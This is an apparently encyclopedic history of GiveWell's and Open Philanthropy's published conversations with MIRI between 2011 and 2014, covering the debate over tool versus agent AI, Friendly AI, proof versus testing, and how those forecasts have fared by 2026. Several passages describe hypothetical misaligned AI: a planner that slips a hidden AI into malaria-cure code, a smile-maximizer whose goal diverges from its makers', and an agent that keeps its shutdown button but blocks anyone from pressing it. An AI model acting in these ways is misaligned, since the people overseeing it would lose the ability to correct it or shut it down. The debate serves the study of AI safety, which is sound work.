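# GiveWell and Open Philanthropy's published conversations with MIRI before the 2016 grant

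## GiveWell's first interviews and its refusal to recommend the institute, 2011–2012

GiveWell investigates charities and publishes recommendations for donors. Between 2011 and 2014 it held several long conversations with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that works on the dangers of very advanced artificial intelligence, and both organizations published notes and transcripts of them. In 2012 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky publicly declined to recommend MIRI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research.

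### People, organisations and conversations

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 after working at a hedge fund. In its early years, GiveWell worked in only a few fields, such as international aid. GiveWell Labs, its project for giving in any field, allowed it to consider groups like the institute. That project later became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving.

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and changed its name in 2013. It focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The institute's staff expected a very powerful AGI to destroy humanity unless its goals matched what humans want. They called a machine with matching goals "Friendly AI" and one without them "Unfriendly AI".

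Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder and research fellow, was the institute's best-known thinker. He wrote the Sequences, more than a million words of essays, many of them about rationality. His readers gathered on the forum LessWrong, where much of the argument with GiveWell took place. Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011 and handled most of the institute's communication with GiveWell from then on.

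GiveWell took up the subject because its readers kept asking about it. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) includes a mock dialogue in which Karnofsky recalls how those exchanges felt around 2009. LessWrong readers tell him they ignore GiveWell's recommendations because they value future people. He replies that he values them too, and they ask why he doesn't then recommend work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. He first answered publicly in June 2010, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), where he said that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor.

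Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the main conversations that followed.

| Date | Participants | Form |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Karnofsky; Jasen Murray and others from the institute | Karnofsky's notes, with the institute's comments |
| 10 May to 24 June 2011 | Karnofsky and the donor Jaan Tallinn; Dario Amodei on the phone call | Paraphrased transcript of the call, then emails |
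| 27 October 2013 | Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt; Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky | Transcript |
| 16 January 2014 | Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky | Edited transcript of 41 pages, with a summary |
| February 2014 (publication) | Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky | Edited emails |

*Conversation with Holden Karnofsky about Future-Oriented Philanthropy* (Muehlhauser, 2014) lists two more conversations, one on making research analyses transparent and one on the indirect effects of doing good.

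### The interview of February 2011

Karnofsky spoke to Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, and wrote up notes that Murray and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, then corrected. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year. Over the previous year it had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. It had no immediate plans for using substantially more money, though it could think of uses, such as an expert panel to sort out contested research in fields like nutrition, and better living and working quarters. It hoped eventually to have a team ready to build a Friendly AI, which could cost several million dollars a year.

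GiveWell assesses an organisation's "room for more funding", meaning how much more money it could put to good use, separately from the quality of its present work. By the institute's own account it had little room, so Karnofsky concluded that it was not yet asking for a recommendation to new donors. He still had to advise its existing donors, and he left the interview undecided between rating the institute a "hold", meaning that current donors should carry on but nobody new should start, and a "sell", meaning that nobody should give.

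He agreed with the institute that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that building a Friendly AI first would do astronomical good. He doubted the team and its approach. Because he knew little about AI research, he looked for evidence that an outsider could judge: patents, publications, commercially viable inventions, or endorsements from impressive people who had examined the mission and believed this group could carry it out. Many impressive people spoke at the institute's annual Singularity Summit, but few endorsed the institute.

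The institute offered Thiel and Tallinn as endorsers and mentioned a friend of the community whom Google had hired for its AGI team. It was also pushing to publish in academic journals. Murray's side said it had little else to show, partly because it kept changing direction. For example, Yudkowsky had been writing a programming language, Flare, that might have impressed people, but dropped it when he decided it solved the wrong problem. Patents and products posed a different problem, because anything useful for building AGI in general might help somebody build an Unfriendly one first.

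If that worry is sound, a brilliant institute and a mediocre one could look much the same from outside, because both would have little to show. To get around this, Karnofsky asked for inventions in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, which would earn money and prestige and hold the staff to a standard other than their own intuitions. The institute did not think this was worth the risk. The interview therefore established what Karnofsky would count as evidence, but it produced almost none.

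Muehlhauser later said that Murray's answers in the interview had represented the institute badly, and Louie Helm, its director of development, compared the interview to asking a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. Helm also believed that Karnofsky had chosen Murray. Karnofsky replied that the institute's president, Michael Vassar, had arranged the meeting, and that Vassar and Willey had both corrected the notes before publication. He wrote in a comment on GiveWell's blog that by January 2012 the institute's representatives were implying that they did have room for more funding, but showed no interest in giving details.

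### Jaan Tallinn and the origin of "tool AI"

Karnofsky had named a talk with Tallinn as his best next step. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas without finding one. In the phone conversation in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, so he thought even badly timed research was better than doing nothing. Karnofsky thought research could come too early to be useful, like an attempt to design Facebook before the internet. Amodei, later a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, suspected that the labels "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" might not apply to what actually happened.

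Then Karnofsky raised an alternative. If engineers could build a computer that worked out what the world would look like after each possible action, they could have it report the answer and leave the acting to people. Such a machine is a kind of oracle AI, a powerful system restricted to answering questions. Tallinn saw the danger in the calculation itself, since a powerful enough system might grab resources, up to and including the planet, in order to produce or check its answer. He thought it would need protective mechanisms. Karnofsky couldn't see what there was to protect against, and on 13 May he sent a program of two lines:

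```
$prediction = prediction_function ($data, $hypothetical_action);
print $prediction;
```

The program takes some data and a description of an action, predicts what would follow, and prints the prediction. Two days later he drew a lasting comparison with Google Maps. A driver enters a destination, Google Maps displays a route, she rules out a road she dislikes, and it displays another, but it never drives the car. A longer version of the program, on 18 May, made the idea more exact. It turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of every action on a fixed list, and reports the action with the best score without carrying it out.

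Tallinn's main worry was that this could easily be changed. Somebody could attach a short "master" program that repeatedly queried the predictor for the best next step and then took it. His example was a loop that queried which packets to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He also distrusted the prediction function, which he called a rug with all the potential problems swept under it, and he expected developers to ask an early AGI for improvements to its own code because that would be the easiest gain.

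Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be enormously dangerous if its owner were greedy. But he argued that a greedy owner would ignore research on Friendliness and a careful one wouldn't need it. He also didn't expect self-improvement to be the machine's first major achievement. Evolution had refined how humans predict over millions of years of trial and error, so a machine that copied the human method on faster hardware might design superweapons or cure diseases well before it could improve the method.

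On 24 June Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's view as he understood it, which was that there was a more than 99% chance that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn himself put the chance of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said the summary was close to his intuitions but not exactly his position. He thought it even more likely that narrower AI would make the institute's work pointless before any AGI existed, or that the whole framework would look silly in fifty years. Each man thought the other's view required too many things to be true at once. Karnofsky pointed out that almost any prediction can be rephrased to look that way, so counting assumptions would not settle the disagreement.

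### The refusal of May 2012

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He published the post only on LessWrong. He wrote that the refusal was GiveWell's position but that the arguments for it were his own.

He began by restating the institute's case. An AGI may arrive within 20 to 100 years. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and will act to get the highest score. Nobody will be able to stop it. Because human values are a tiny subset of possible values, almost any utility function chosen without great care will lead to catastrophe. Somebody therefore has to work out a theory of Friendliness beforehand.

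Karnofsky answered with a scenario in which the institute has built the AGI and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked its formal argument that the utility function is Friendly. Even then, he put the chance of a disaster as bad as an Unfriendly AI at more than 90%, because he thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, on cryptography, where after decades of practice researchers still find that a proof of security was wrong or proved the wrong thing. Karnofsky also thought the programmers might capture their values faithfully and find that the values themselves were catastrophic, or the machine might have good goals and a flawed model of the world that showed only after it had changed a great deal. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90% figure.

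Taken alone, this means only that Friendliness theory can't reduce the danger by much. To argue that the institute might be making things worse, Karnofsky needed the distinction between an *agent* and a *tool* from the Tallinn emails. He defined both as starting by calculating, from existing data, which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then executes the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. He distinguished the tool from an oracle, which the institute usually discussed as an agent with its own goals that is kept confined. A tool may misunderstand a question, but it has no reason to deceive anyone because it has no goals to hide.

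Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he thought it natural to expect the same of AGI, and he thought a tool-AGI could help solve the Friendliness problem itself. It bothered him that the institute seemed never to have considered this. The papers its supporters sent him assumed from the start that an AGI would be an agent, and one included this in its definition of AI. He had also heard the reply that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He wrote that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to use a theory of Friendliness, and that security measures would do more good.

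His remaining objection was that the institute's scenario was far too specific. It required a sudden jump to AGI, but specialised programs might first change the world so much that today's theory became useless. Programmers might also never have to choose between "intelligent" and "Friendly", since they judged Siri's intelligence, for instance, by how helpful it was. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

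So he expected the institute's work to have no effect or, if it had one, to raise the risk of extinction. He based both 90% figures on intuition, not data. His main objections did not include his doubts about whether AGI was near, how powerful it would be, and whether it would attack humans rather than bargain with them. He wrote that if those doubts had been his only objections, he would have found the case strong enough to invest in.

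The rest of Karnofsky's post was about the organisation. The institute still lacked the endorsements, and Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom supporters cited, seemed to him to disagree with it on the main points. Its staff appeared to believe that they were unusually rational without having achieved much that would show it. He had enjoyed most of the Sequences but didn't think they showed this either, just as good essays about basketball don't prove that the author can play. The staff also spent much of their time on rationality training and popular books, although the stated goal was a theory of Friendliness. Finally, he cited a theft of $118,803, which he dated to 2009, when the institute's budget was $541,080. He considered the loss, about 22% of that budget, a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public account of it.

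Some supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered, because the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging, the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should override everything else. In the 2010 comments on GiveWell's blog, he said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the numbers. But he objected to giving money when the donor can't reliably estimate the probability and gives only because the mind can't comfortably assign a low enough one.

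Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, replied that people can often be confident of a lower limit on a probability even when they can't name a figure. A vote in an American swing state has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody calls voting a case of Pascal's mugging. The same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save about seven lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Karnofsky answered that he could not comfortably set any lower limit on the institute's chance of success.

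Karnofsky had also argued in two essays that donors should adjust a poorly supported estimate of a charity's impact towards what charities normally achieve. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, objected that the probability distributions in Karnofsky's examples would have almost ruled out historic successes such as the eradication of smallpox. Karnofsky replied that he had never said extraordinary claims should be ignored, only that they needed extraordinary evidence. In the 2011 interview, the institute's representatives had told him that others might use Pascal's mugging, the argument from a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, to support giving to the institute, but that the institute itself did not.

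Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund earmarked for the cause and wait. He thought that withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than giving it, though he did not say that the institute should have no money. He called the cause promising and planned to investigate it. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply if the institute's director or a majority of its board had authorised them.

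### The replies

Karnofsky printed Muehlhauser's reaction to a draft at the top of the post. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in writing by the institute. In the first comment on the post, he listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a strategic plan, a working donor database, monthly progress reports and a list of its research problems. It tracked the costs of its major projects. Three or four people regularly checked the bank accounts, and it had won court judgments to recover much of the stolen money. He claimed only that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

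Yudkowsky added that the improvements could not have happened without more funding, which, if true, would count against Karnofsky's advice to withhold it. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed with his colleague, writing that most of the changes had cost very little and came from a beginner's handbook for nonprofits. He had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, but he thought the institute now needed more money. For a funder, this exchange is probably better evidence than the list, because the new director conceded a point that hurt his own fundraising.

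Yudkowsky challenged the idea of tool AI at length on 12 June. He wrote that Google Maps searches for a route without examining every possible one, and that a search over plans for the whole world would have to be vastly more inventive. Computer scientists needed some thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. He argued that a planner that outdid them would need more than a copy of human intuition on faster hardware. It would have to be capable of original research and of writing its own code.

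Yudkowsky argued that the display step hid problems too. A chess computer's true reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions. If the designers require answers that people can understand, the machine has to choose its words for their effect on people. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine reports that he will certainly die soon, he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. Judging whether a tool was safe would therefore require the same specialists the institute was trying to recruit.

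He denied that the institute had been negligent, noting that neither John McCarthy nor Marvin Minsky, both founders of AI research, had proposed tool AI as the obvious solution, and that the leading textbook hadn't either. He also pointed out that much software acts without asking anyone, including factory robots and programs that trade shares in microseconds. On the first 90% figure, he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 brilliant people would miss something, and argued that the complexity of human values is finite.

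On 10 July, Muehlhauser answered the remaining objections in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He argued that if tools are no safer than agents, the first 90% figure means only that Friendly AI is very hard, which the institute had always maintained. He added that even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh could build an agent. In response to the charge of specificity, he described the institute's task more broadly, as training experts who could judge which approaches to AI were safe, whatever form AI took. He conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its people, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. With Yudkowsky's reply and the list of reforms, the authorised response came to 13,940 words, out of the 50,000 on offer. In the comments, the institute, whose books still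 had no outside audit, explained that its board had disclosed the theft despite expecting donors to punish it for doing so.

Karnofsky thanked Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky but did not change his recommendation. He granted that several of his criticisms lost force if the institute's mission was as broad as Muehlhauser now described it. But he argued that donors to a broad mission have to trust the people running it, because they can't check it against promised results as they could a narrow mission such as developing a theory of Friendliness. Those people therefore need to be more impressive in general. Muehlhauser had offered the Sequences, the Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's popular Harry Potter fan fiction as achievements. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but didn't think they were enough. He also wanted to compare the institute with every charity that asks for money, while Muehlhauser and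 Yudkowsky compared it with the few others working on the same risk.

Karnofsky tried to be more precise about tools by sketching a tool version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It would display its plans and answer questions about their effects. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can pursue goals only about its own sensory input, so the formula could not express what Karnofsky wanted. Karnofsky accepted that these were real difficulties, but said ordinary programmers had overcome similar ones. Nobody could follow a dump of Google Maps' calculations, for example, but the map on the screen makes them usable. He asked why AGI should be different. Yudkowsky distrusted arguments from a favourite comparison, because everybody has a different one. He pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's contest for predicting film ratings, a blend of 107 algorithms, and said it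 would be hard to work out why it made a particular recommendation. Karnofsky guessed that its builders did have good ways of seeing this. He asked the institute for detailed examples of existing software where the tool approach had failed and developers had needed something closer to a proof of safety in advance.

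## The October 2013 meeting on MIRI's research strategy

By 2013 Karnofsky was regularly talking about MIRI with Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. According to MIRI's transcript, Karnofsky opened the meeting of 27 October by saying that the three of them often called MIRI's strategy bad, although he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. He presumably needed the other two for the technical parts of the argument, which he couldn't judge himself.

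He named three questions: whether MIRI should aim mainly to build its own Friendly AI or to publish results anybody could use, whether its technical results would be valuable in either case, and whether it was engaging the right community of researchers.

### MIRI's turn to mathematics

MIRI had recently given up most of its work outside research. MIRI (2013) explained in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over its rationality training and that Singularity University had acquired the Singularity Summit. MIRI would now do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. This partly addressed Karnofsky's 2012 complaint that the staff spent much of their time on other things.

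The plan distinguished problems that nobody could yet state precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values, from problems that were already mathematical. MIRI's main example of a mathematical problem was the "Löbian obstacle". A self-improving AI has to decide whether to trust a rewritten version of itself. If it reasons by formal proof, it would ideally prove that whatever the new version proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, is an obstacle because a consistent system can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

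MIRI argued that good strategic research was hard to fund because few people knew enough to do it, whereas a mathematician could work on a clearly defined problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours of its posting. Small workshops cost about $5,000 each and let MIRI try out ways of producing research before it hired anyone. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reported that the quantity of public Friendly AI research that year, regardless of quality, was roughly equal to that of all earlier years combined.

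At the meeting, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended the change differently. Yudkowsky thought civilisation was not dealing with the problem and that MIRI should therefore "just go do it". He had little hope that handing a set of results to a reckless AGI project 30 years later would work, because the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the beginning. He said that a careful project had to exist, though not necessarily in MIRI's basement.

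Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would make technical progress, but most of his reasons for doing technical research were different. He thought technical problems attracted very able people, who might then think about strategy as well, and that academics took such problems more seriously. He also expected to learn some things, such as how much harder it is to build a Friendly AI than any other AGI, only by trying to build one. A funder could accept most of this case while doubting that MIRI would ever build an AI.

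### Testing and proof

Steinhardt doubted that safety had to come in at the foundations. He thought that the more technical work was done on safety, the later engineers could add it. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system inside a Friendly AI if Google had built it to be about as good as the human visual cortex, using statistical methods whose workings are hard to read. Yudkowsky basically would, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the module only formed beliefs. Building in safety "from the ground up" therefore covered less than Steinhardt and Amodei had feared, since Yudkowsky wanted rigour in the parts that choose policies and, above all, in the parts that rewrite the system's own code.

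The participants then argued about what evidence could justify trusting those parts. Yudkowsky accepted statistical evidence when its assumptions hold. If someone draws 1,000 times from a barrel without a failure, and the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, he would put the chance that the next one fails below 1 in 1,000. But he argued that a machine that becomes superintelligent enters conditions that none of its tests covered, so its next action no longer comes from the same distribution as the tests.

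Self-modification adds a second difficulty, because each change of code could permanently distort the system's goals. If every change carried an independent 0.1% risk, the goals would survive 1,000 changes only about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). Yudkowsky therefore wanted something close to a proof that the system would keep reasoning soundly however often it rewrote itself. He considered formal logic a terrible fit for the outside world and did not expect to prove theorems about it.

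Steinhardt replied that the world changes constantly, and that a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. He said the brain keeps working after losing a part because no small core makes its decisions. Yudkowsky answered that brains do break when their surroundings change, and that people can't edit their own code. Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and duplicate the hardware. Steinhardt thought this was a poor guide because space is an unusually simple environment.

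By this point, none of the participants was defending proof alone or testing alone. They still disagreed about how far testing could be relied on, and they had only analogies to settle the question.

Steinhardt and Muehlhauser came closer to agreeing in a conversation of 21 January 2014, which MIRI (2014) also published. Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, imagined a small, formally verified core that makes the decisions, surrounded by unverified modules for vision and movement. Engineers had already done something similar with seL4, a verified operating system kernel. Steinhardt still wasn't certain that anyone had to prove systems safe, but he wanted more flexible verification methods that mixed logic with probability. Both men guessed that program synthesis, the automatic generation of software from a specification, was more likely to be useful than MIRI's work on decision theory.

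### The machine that makes people smile

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger of changed conditions with the example of an AI that makes people smile. While it is weak, it can do this only by making them happy, and its programmers watch it succeed 10,000 times. Once it is strong enough, it fills the universe with smiling faces instead.

Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI. Amodei found it odd that a machine with a detailed model of what makes people smile would have such a brittle goal. Yudkowsky said they had misread the example. He said the machine understood the difference between happiness and a smile, but the programmers knew only its track record and had never known its goal.

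He then contrasted beliefs with values. A machine with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so reality "bites back" and the parts that still work can detect the error. A faulty goal produces no such feedback, so if an accident changes 10% of a utility function, the other 90% gives the machine no reason to correct the change.

Steinhardt agreed that facts alone can't tell a machine what to value. But he expected a capable AI to form the concept of what people really want, if only to predict them. That concept would be perhaps one in a thousand, and nothing would connect it to the AI's actions. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would form the concept at all. He thought an AI with the goal of making paperclips would need to know how people behave and how to fool them, but would have no reason to work out what they would want if, say, they didn't feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Their disagreement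 had narrowed from whether the smiling-face machine was absurd to which concepts an AI would learn on its own.

Steinhardt also thought commercial developers would have reasons to work on this. He mentioned programs that watch an expert drive and infer the goals behind the driving. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem of building an AI that learns its goals from people. Steinhardt knew of nobody, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years.

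### Oracles and readable machines

Karnofsky interrupted to say that everyone seemed to be assuming that at some point somebody would write down a goal and press "go". He expected many chances to test and learn before then. The group then returned to his idea of a tool and the closely related idea of an oracle.

Yudkowsky thought an oracle without goals could be built, but that it might take 50 more years of work than a Friendly AI. This surprised Amodei, and the dispute about oracles became largely about how long they would take. Yudkowsky expected people and AIs to build AGI together, and he couldn't see how a system without goals would help to design itself. Steinhardt and Amodei pointed out that compilers and proof assistants already help programmers without having goals.

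Yudkowsky worried more about an AI that makes plans for people to follow. In his example, people ask it for the code for a facility that makes proteins to cure malaria. The code works, but it also contains a small AI with a label like "malaria cure efficiency enhancer". Amodei answered that the planning AI's owners could have it predict what would happen with and without that component, and would see that the outcomes differed. Yudkowsky said they would see this unless somebody had stopped the planning AI from looking more than a year ahead because that seemed safer. He compared such precautions to whack-a-mole, because almost any goal gives a powerful AI reasons to manipulate people and resist shutdown.

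Yudkowsky then conceded that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because making an AI's internal workings transparent was easier than he thought. Amodei called this "the linchpin point".

Yudkowsky was pessimistic because, he said, researchers have historically found an algorithm that works, then tried to understand it, and used it anyway if they failed. Steinhardt thought that getting an algorithm to work and understanding it went together, since programmers have to understand a system well enough to debug it. In passing, Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out, and Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". The meeting produced a question that later research could answer, which the 2012 exchange had not.

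### Waiting for tools and recruiting academics

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky each discovered that the other thought he was underestimating how hard Friendly AI is. Karnofsky thought the problem was so hard that nobody had a realistic chance of solving it without better AI tools, and he wanted to study it by experimenting on a working AI in a laboratory. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky answered that AI development might move too fast for this, and that tools powerful enough to help might not be safe. They cleared up the misunderstanding but still disagreed about timing.

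For the same reason, Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and that it had to become an academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky doubted that academics would do the work well, because people who proposed designs for Friendly AI hardly ever attacked their own ideas the way computer security specialists routinely do. Karnofsky suspected that academics didn't take the subject seriously yet. He thought they chiefly lacked "cause neutrality", a willingness to choose problems by their importance. Amodei asked for examples from outside Friendly AI and didn't get a convincing one, which left Yudkowsky judging other people's ability by a disputed standard.

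Muehlhauser was puzzled by this part of the argument, since he saw much of his daily work as engaging with academia. He suggested that the real disagreements were about which academics to approach and how much to publish, given MIRI's old worry about helping someone build a dangerous AGI. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with AI researchers like Steinhardt and his colleagues, and less with whichever academics would pay attention.

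The meeting did clear up another misunderstanding, which was Steinhardt's belief that MIRI considered the Löbian obstacle a real barrier to AI. Yudkowsky said it might never arise in practice, and that he valued it as a problem defined clearly enough for other people to start working on. He thought MIRI had to do between 50% and 80% of the work on a problem before outsiders could take it over. Amodei thought it would be enough to describe the problem in plain English and argue well for its importance.

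Yudkowsky asked for an AI that pursues a goal and can rewrite itself but has no incentive to remove its shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed running any algorithm on a machine that regularly checks an input and halts if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine, and that an intelligent program would build itself a new one without it. Steinhardt then suggested an agent that maximizes utility while always preserving its response to the signal. Yudkowsky replied that such an agent would keep the button but put its hand in the way of anyone trying to press it. Steinhardt agreed and now understood the problem, but he didn't think it was the right one to work on yet, because other problems had to come first, such as how an AI can reason about itself as part of its environment.

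The exchange gives some support to both sides. An able researcher needed several attempts to understand what Yudkowsky meant, but he eventually did so through conversation, without finished mathematics to read.

Before this, Karnofsky had listed what they still had to settle. They had discussed at length whether to build in Friendliness from the ground up and whether to engage academia. The question a funder most needed answered was whether MIRI's research agenda was a good one, and he said they had not talked about that at all.

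### How the participants made the record

The participants recorded and transcribed much of the conversation, then edited and paraphrased it for clarity, brevity and privacy. The edited transcript is 62 pages long. Steinhardt also drafted a summary, but Yudkowsky thought it expressed several of his views badly and wrote his own versions. Steinhardt kept his statements and added Yudkowsky's replies instead of trying to agree on a common text with him, and Muehlhauser circulated the combined summary. The participants dropped a couple of points because they couldn't agree on the wording, and published the remaining twelve once everyone was happy with them.

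A reader can't tell where the private passages were or what the dropped points concerned. The paraphrase also makes it risky to rely on anyone's exact words, and the two published versions don't always match. For example, in the summary Steinhardt holds that AIs below human level will not have a huge impact on the development of later ones, but at that point in the transcript he says only that programmers already have software to assist them.

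In an August 2013 interview with MIRI, *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*, Karnofsky had described the work involved in producing such records. GiveWell spent perhaps half of its research time writing up its thinking, so in a sense its staff could have learned twice as much by keeping their findings to themselves. Getting third parties comfortable with publication was also a challenge. This mattered more for GiveWell Labs, which learned more from conversations and less from studies than GiveWell's older work did.

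Yet he said he would spend almost as much time on writing even if no outsider could read the results. Writing made the staff notice issues they had forgotten and sometimes reopen an investigation, and it helped new employees catch up. In October, however, MIRI's staff and Steinhardt did most of the writing. The published record contains the participants' arguments but not what Karnofsky concluded from them. Two years later, Open Philanthropy's own staff compiled the notes published as *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), which give Steinhardt's major points.

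### How the forecasts have fared

In April 2023 a LessWrong post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, returned to Karnofsky's claim that a tool should be the default picture of AGI. One reader credited him with roughly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought the essayist Gwern was winning the argument. Gwern had predicted that AIs that could act for themselves would be more capable and more valuable than tools, and developers were already turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a comment on the same post called both sides "fairly wrong", because the models were more general than the tool camp had expected but "extremely non-agentic".

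That description no longer holds. By late 2026 the leading models work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yudkowsky wrote in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" doing Google Maps, and he was right about the direction the field would take. His expectation that people and AIs would build later AIs together has also held up better than the view the summary attributes to Steinhardt.

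Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei had a better sense than Yudkowsky of what would come first. He had estimated that an oracle without goals would come some 50 years after Friendly AI was solved. But ChatGPT was answering questions in ordinary English within ten years of the meeting, and nobody had to solve Friendly AI first. Yudkowsky was thinking of much more powerful systems, so his mistake about the order doesn't refute his fears about where AI development leads.

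Steinhardt's guess about human concepts also looks good. Readers of the 2023 post discussed a story MIRI had used about a machine that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room to make sure it is full. ChatGPT usually takes such requests as people mean them, which one reader attributed to its training on human language and examples of dialogue. Developers were therefore working, far sooner than Yudkowsky had predicted, on how machines learn what people want. Another reader warned that such a model might still hide some of what it was doing, and Yudkowsky had always accepted that a machine could understand people without sharing their aims.

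Later events have supported Yudkowsky's view on transparency, though for a reason he did not foresee. Neural networks, which he thought had lost out, became the basis of the leading systems. Developers used them without being able to read most of their internal workings, much as he had predicted, and methods of monitoring them are still imperfect in 2026.

Karnofsky was right that AI safety could become a field. *Practically a Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes it as medium-sized and respectable, with teams at OpenAI, DeepMind, Stanford, Cambridge and Berkeley. He also hoped that people would rally once they recognised a technology as dangerous, but by his own account that has gone less well. He has since joined Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei now runs, and told Robert Wiblin in an interview that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as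 possible, though he still gave roughly even odds of a good outcome.

MIRI later moved closer to its critics' position. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* set out a research agenda for systems similar to the machine learning of the time. In 2024, as readers of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* noted, MIRI shifted its focus from technical research to policy and outreach, which it had decided in 2013 to leave mostly to others.

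## The 2014 conversations on whether existential risk deserves money

On 16 January 2014, less than three months after the meeting on research strategy, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again to discuss whether a philanthropist should pay to reduce existential risk at all. A misunderstanding about the term takes up much of the first nine pages of Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014). Karnofsky took an existential risk to be an event that would kill everyone more or less at once. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser meant anything that would leave humanity drastically short of its potential, including never settling other stars.

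Karnofsky preferred to talk about global catastrophic risks, meaning worldwide disasters whether or not humanity could recover from them. He drew a curve on a whiteboard showing living standards and human control over the environment, flat for most of history and then rising steeply. He argued that nobody fully understands why the rise began, so a disaster that knocked humanity off the curve might be about as frightening as extinction. Yudkowsky replied that a 90% chance of losing humanity's long-term future is 90 times as bad as a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought the estimates involved too much guesswork to support such distinctions. He also drew a large circle of possible catastrophes for bioterrorism and another for climate change, each with a thin slice for extinction. Yudkowsky didn't dispute either drawing.

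They cleared up the confusion when Yudkowsky pointed out that sudden destruction was only one of four categories in the original paper on existential risk. But GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014), which Karnofsky wrote that July, again explains existential risk as the risk of complete human extinction.

### Good works and long-range plans

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser agreed that their main dispute was about how much anyone can work out about the future. Yudkowsky expected humanity's path to depend on something unlike anything happening today, such as a self-improving AI. Karnofsky also expected AGI to be one of the jumps along the way, but he had less confidence in any particular picture of the future. In his view, people had mostly made progress by doing useful things without knowing where they would lead, as with the steam engine. "The track record of doing something good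 is really good," he said, whereas the record of long-range visions was really bad. He wanted GiveWell to support both ordinary good works and work on the most likely disasters.

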